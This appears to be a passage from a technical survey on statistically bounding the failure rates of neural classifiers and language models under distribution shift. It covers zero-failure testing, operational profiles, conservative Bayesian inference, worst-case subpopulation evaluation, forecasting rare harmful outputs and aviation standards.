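(1 − φ)ᴺ = 0.05, so φ = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N,

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. For 3,000 passes the bound is 0.1%. If the true failure rate were higher, a run of 3,000 passes would occur less than 5% of the time. A bound of 1% takes 299 passes and a bound of 0.01% takes 29,956. A single failure among 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.16%.

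Engineers have long used this calculation for protection systems in nuclear plants. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, mention the Sizewell B power station in Britain, where 5,000 simulated emergencies supported a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. They also list the conditions in IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety. More than 100 independent tests must run without a failure, the test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in use, and the tester must be able to detect every failure.

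These conditions are harder to meet for a neural network. If 3,000 video frames come from 150 clips and the network gets each clip entirely right or entirely wrong, the tester has only 150 independent tests and the bound is 2%. If the people checking the answers miss half of the failures, the bound doubles.

Most classifiers would also fail such a test. LeNet-5, which is 98.68% accurate on ordinary digits, would get about 40 of 3,000 wrong. Zero-failure testing therefore suits narrowly defined failures, such as missing the same pedestrian in ten consecutive frames. Testers must define the failure carefully because developers can tune a system to pass, a possibility that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) takes into account. A detector that reports a pedestrian in every frame never misses one, so testers must also limit false alarms.

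### Carrying the bound across a limited shift

Let f(x) be the probability that the network fails on input x. The source failure rate is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all inputs, and the deployment failure rate is the sum of q(x)f(x). Using the same f in both sums assumes that the network is equally likely to fail on a given input in testing and in deployment.

If no kind of input is more than five times as frequent in deployment, then q(x) ≤ 5p(x) for every x, and

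sum of q(x)f(x) ≤ 5 × sum of p(x)f(x) ≤ 5 × 0.1% = 0.5%.

Suppose the tester knows only that the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.05. This distance is the sum of q(x) − p(x) over the inputs that became more frequent. The failure rate changes by the sum of (q(x) − p(x))f(x) over all inputs. Inputs that became rarer cannot increase this sum, and f(x) is at most 1, so the failure rate can rise by at most 0.05. The bound is therefore 0.1% + 5% = 5.1%.

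The second bound is much weaker because it allows for entirely new inputs. If 5% of deployment images show snow and no source image does, the distance can be 0.05, and the network may fail on every snowy image. A limit on the ratio excludes this case, because snowy images could be at most five times as common in deployment as in the source, where there are none. More tests don't reduce the distance, so after 300,000 passes the second bound is still just above 5%, while the first has fallen to 0.005%.

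The ratio limit gives a better bound because the tests have already sampled every kind of input that can occur in deployment. The shift it allows isn't necessarily smaller, since deployment could consist entirely of one fifth of the source inputs, a total variation distance of 0.8.

Neither limit is easy to establish from data. A shift may not show up in the confidence scores, so a small distance between the scores doesn't justify the 5.1%. The bounds also don't cover concept shift, which changes f(x) itself.

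### When the tester knows the classes of input

A tester can often describe the shift in more detail by dividing the inputs into classes. An *operational profile* gives how often each class occurs in use. Bishop and Povyakalo derive a bound on the failure rate for when this profile differs from the mix of classes in the tests.

Suppose class i has nᵢ tests, all passed, and an unknown failure rate φᵢ. The probability of passing everything is at most exp(−(n₁φ₁ + n₂φ₂ + …)). For this to be at least 5%, the sum n₁φ₁ + n₂φ₂ + … can't exceed 3. If class i makes up a share qᵢ of deployment, the worst case puts all of the failures in the class with the most deployment inputs per test, which gives

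deployment failure rate ≤ 3 × the largest value of qᵢ/nᵢ.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 3,000 tests cover five classes, and the rarest class has only six tests. If deployment matches the tests, the bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the rarest class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of inputs, a 51-fold increase, the formula gives a bound of 5.1%, and an exact calculation gives 4.0%.

Adding tests to the right classes can prevent most of this increase. If any one class's share of deployment might rise by ten percentage points, adding 300 tests to the rarest class lowers the worst-case bound from 4.0% to 0.22%, and adding 300 to each of the five classes returns it to 0.1%. A tester who knows only that no class will exceed 60% of deployment needs about 1,800 passes in every class to get the same 0.1% bound.

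The method assumes that the failure rate within each class stays the same. If "night" covers both lit streets and unlit country roads, a move from one to the other changes φᵢ without changing the profile. The classes should therefore be narrow enough that the inputs within each are about equally difficult.

### Using evidence from before the test

A tester may have reasons to trust a system before testing it, such as the record of an earlier version. Bayesian methods express that trust as a prior distribution over possible failure rates and update it with the test results. But few testers can justify a complete prior. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the tester specifies only a few properties of the prior, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that has them.

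In the version that *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate already meets an engineering goal ε. Suppose the tester wants to show that the rate is at most 0.1%. The least favourable prior places probability θ exactly at ε, the acceptable value at which passes are least likely. It places the rest just above 0.1%, where an unacceptable system is most likely to pass. After n passes, the tester's confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% is therefore at least

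θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − 0.001)ⁿ).

With a goal of 0.01%, reaching 95% confidence takes about 5,710 passes if θ is 10%, 3,270 if θ is 50%, and 830 if θ is 90%. Strong prior evidence can replace thousands of tests, so it matters where θ came from. If θ is based on experience with source data, a shift can invalidate it.

The formula assumes independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, and develops a conservative method that allows for these correlations.

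*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) discusses the common practice of fixing the fault after a failure and starting the count again. It cites an earlier result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the full record, including the failure, and assuming the fix changed nothing is more conservative. Even that may be too optimistic for a neural network, because the fix is usually retraining, which can also make previously correct answers wrong. The new version therefore needs its own tests.

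### Combining local robustness with an operational profile

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, estimate the failure rate with many artificial tests around known inputs. They divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. For each cell they estimate its share of deployment inputs, Opᵢ, and the share of random inputs in it that the network misclassifies, λᵢ. The estimated failure rate is

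Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … .

The shares Opᵢ can come from unlabelled deployment data, so the estimate can reflect a covariate shift. The labels come from source examples in the same cell. If a cell contains no source examples, the method uses the label the network predicts most often there. If a cell contains source examples of different classes, the method counts the whole cell as misclassified.

The results raise doubts about this treatment of empty cells. In the first example, the inputs are points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The network's test error was 1.8%, but the method estimated a failure rate of 0.489%, with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.490%. On another artificial dataset, the test error was 8.0% and the upper bound was 0.83%. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data are a random sample of deployment inputs, which would make the test error an unbiased estimate of the failure rate.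 An upper bound nearly ten times lower than that estimate, as on the second dataset, is hard to reconcile with this assumption. A likely explanation is that the method counts an empty cell as free of errors even when the network misclassifies every input in it.

The bounds also look too close to the estimates. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the printed bounds match the estimate plus 1.96 times the figure in the variance column. If that column contains variances, the first bound should be about 0.9%.

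For images, there are far too many cells to test them all. Zhao and colleagues compressed the images and tested only the most frequent cells. They estimated a failure rate of 3.7% on MNIST, where the test error was 2.4%, and 23.4% on CIFAR-10, where the test error was 8.5%. They gave no upper bounds for these datasets.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) test small regions around randomly selected known images and weight each region by its estimated frequency. This seems to count frequency twice, because common kinds of image already make up most of the known images. On MNIST, the weighted estimates were much lower than the unweighted averages.

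Dong and colleagues also found that training on adversarial images lowered the estimated failure rate, although it raised the CIFAR-10 test error from 8.5% to 16.3%. The estimate mainly reflects how well a network withstands small changes to its inputs. It may be useful to a tester concerned about sensor noise, but it can't replace a test on labelled deployment inputs.

### Searching for the worst accuracy within a set of shifts

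*Distributionally robust evaluation* estimates the lowest accuracy that any shift in a stated set could cause. If the set contains every shift that makes no input more than c times as frequent as in the source data, the worst deployment population consists of the fraction 1/c of source inputs on which the network does worst. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) uses this equivalence to measure how stable a model is.

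Suppose a network has an error rate of 2% on daytime images, 8% at night and 20% in rain. The source data contain 60% daytime, 25% night and 15% rain images, so the overall error rate is 6.2%. If no condition can become more than 2.5 times as frequent, the worst 40% of the source population consists of all the rain and night images, and the error rate after the shift is at most (15 × 20% + 25 × 8%)/40 = 12.5%. If the shift could also select individual images within each condition, the bound would be 2.5 × 6.2% = 15.5%, so a tester who can describe more precisely what may change gets a tighter bound.

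The tester can also fix the frequencies of some variables while letting others shift, as in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*. For example, if a fleet stays in one city, the tester might fix the mix of road types and let the weather on each type vary.

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024), the tester chooses the attributes that define the subpopulations and the smallest size to consider. The procedure first estimates the model's performance for each combination of attributes, then finds the group of the chosen size on which the model performs worst. This can reveal a weakness that appears only where several attributes coincide, such as in elderly patients scanned on an old machine. But, as with Mandoline's slicing functions, the procedure misses weaknesses unrelated to the chosen attributes.

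Another way to define the set is by a distance. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) bounds the worst performance over all distributions within a given Hellinger distance of the source distribution. For a plain failure rate, a short calculation gives the worst case. If the source rate is φ and the distance is at most ρ, the deployment rate ψ must satisfy

√(φψ) + √((1 − φ)(1 − ψ)) ≥ 1 − ρ².

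With φ = 0.1% and ρ = 0.05, ψ can't exceed about 1.0%. This is much lower than the 5.1% bound for a total variation distance of 0.05, because a Hellinger distance of 0.05 allows at most about 0.5% of inputs to be entirely new. A classifier with a 10% error rate could reach 20% at a Hellinger distance of 0.1.

The method in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* needs no access to the network's internals. The paper reports non-vacuous bounds (ones that exclude at least some outcomes) for EfficientNet-B7, a large image network, on ImageNet, and describes them as the first for a problem of that size. The bounds hold only for the stated Hellinger distance, which a tester can't reliably measure between two collections of photographs.

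The set of shifts therefore has to come from knowledge of the application. Records from past years can show how much the frequency of each condition has varied, and the system's purpose may determine the smallest group it must serve well. A tester who can't justify a limit on the shift can instead report the largest shift the system would tolerate. If the failure rate is at most 0.1% on the source data and may be at most 1% after the shift, the system meets the requirement as long as no input becomes more than ten times as frequent. Someone who knows the deployment can then judge whether the shift is likely to stay within that limit.

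### Extrapolating to rare failures of language models

A language model may answer billions of prompts, so even a bound of 0.1% allows a million failures per billion answers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of queries by the measured failure rate to get the expected number of incidents. It does this for three definitions of failure, because a rate that counts only harmful answers can differ from one that also counts missing refusals and gibberish. Its 9,000 answers per model came from 90 prompts, so they are much less informative about other prompts than about those 90.

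Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. For each prompt they estimate P, the probability that a random answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it into a score, s = −log(−log P), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(share of prompts scoring above s) = a × s + b.

Extending the line gives −(log n + b)/a as the score that one prompt in n will exceed. (The paper prints b with the wrong sign in this step.) Suppose one prompt in 100 has a P of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a P of at least 10⁻⁴. Making n ten times larger has shrunk the exponent by a factor of 1.5, from 6 to 4, and on the line each further tenfold increase does the same. One prompt in 10,000 should then reach about 10⁻²·⁷, and one in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%.

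Jones and colleagues tested this on generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest P among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In most of these experiments, P was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, not of any harmful answer.

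The forecast assumes that test and deployment prompts have the same distribution and that the tail continues in a straight line. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that, on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of a response beginning with an offensive word for all eleven models they tested. If a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the other prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two prompt distributions can be very close by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases if the deployment is large enough. A test that detects no shift therefore offers little protection against rare failures.

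Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its failures follow the line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. Because a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, they checked longer answers in a game where the model had to keep a password secret. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 answers, and the fine-tuned model leaked it in none.

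Other methods sample rare failures more often than they would normally occur and then correct for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them to match the real one. With 500 samples, it estimates probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ that a given prompt produces an unsafe answer, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no unsafe answers.

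*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability that a prompt causes an extremely long or repetitive answer by searching for such prompts in rounds. Each round keeps the worst prompts and generates similar ones. If two rounds each keep the worst 10%, and 30% of the final prompts cross the threshold for length or repetition, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. Eshra and colleagues caution that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment, because the prompts come from an artificial distribution over word fragments.

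OpenAI's approach is closer to real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams and colleagues (2026) have a new model respond in the context of past conversations and count its failures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they tested this on four GPT-5-series models with about 1.3 million conversations, and fixed the predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at its usage data. AlgeriaTech News reports that the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and in some cases by up to about tenfold, and that the method can't detect failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Even without any shift, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below that limit takes about 600,000 independent messages without a failure. The method also assumes that future users will behave like past ones,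 but people looking for ways to misuse a new model may not.

### What standards ask about deployment data

IEC 61508's first condition is that test inputs have the same distribution as inputs in use, so the deployment data are part of the evidence. A tester who relies on the zero-failure formula has to show where the operational profile came from, and needs a further argument if the profile may change.

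The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024) has published a concept paper with guidance for machine-learning systems that assist people and those that make decisions automatically under human oversight. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, explains that the guidance requires developers to define an *operational design domain*, which describes the conditions under which the machine-learning component will operate. Developers also use it to manage their data. EASA specifies some properties of the domain but, according to Werner, no format or method for defining it.

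*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes defining the operational design domain by the parameters of the data. Developers of self-driving cars usually define it by driving scenarios. Parameters make it easier to check whether a test set includes every permitted combination of, for example, altitude and visibility.

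A list of permitted conditions doesn't specify how often each one occurs. If the list includes fog, there could be fog on 1% of flights or on 30%, and the failure rate may differ greatly between the two. To bound the failure rate, the tester also has to record the expected frequency of each condition and how far that frequency could rise.
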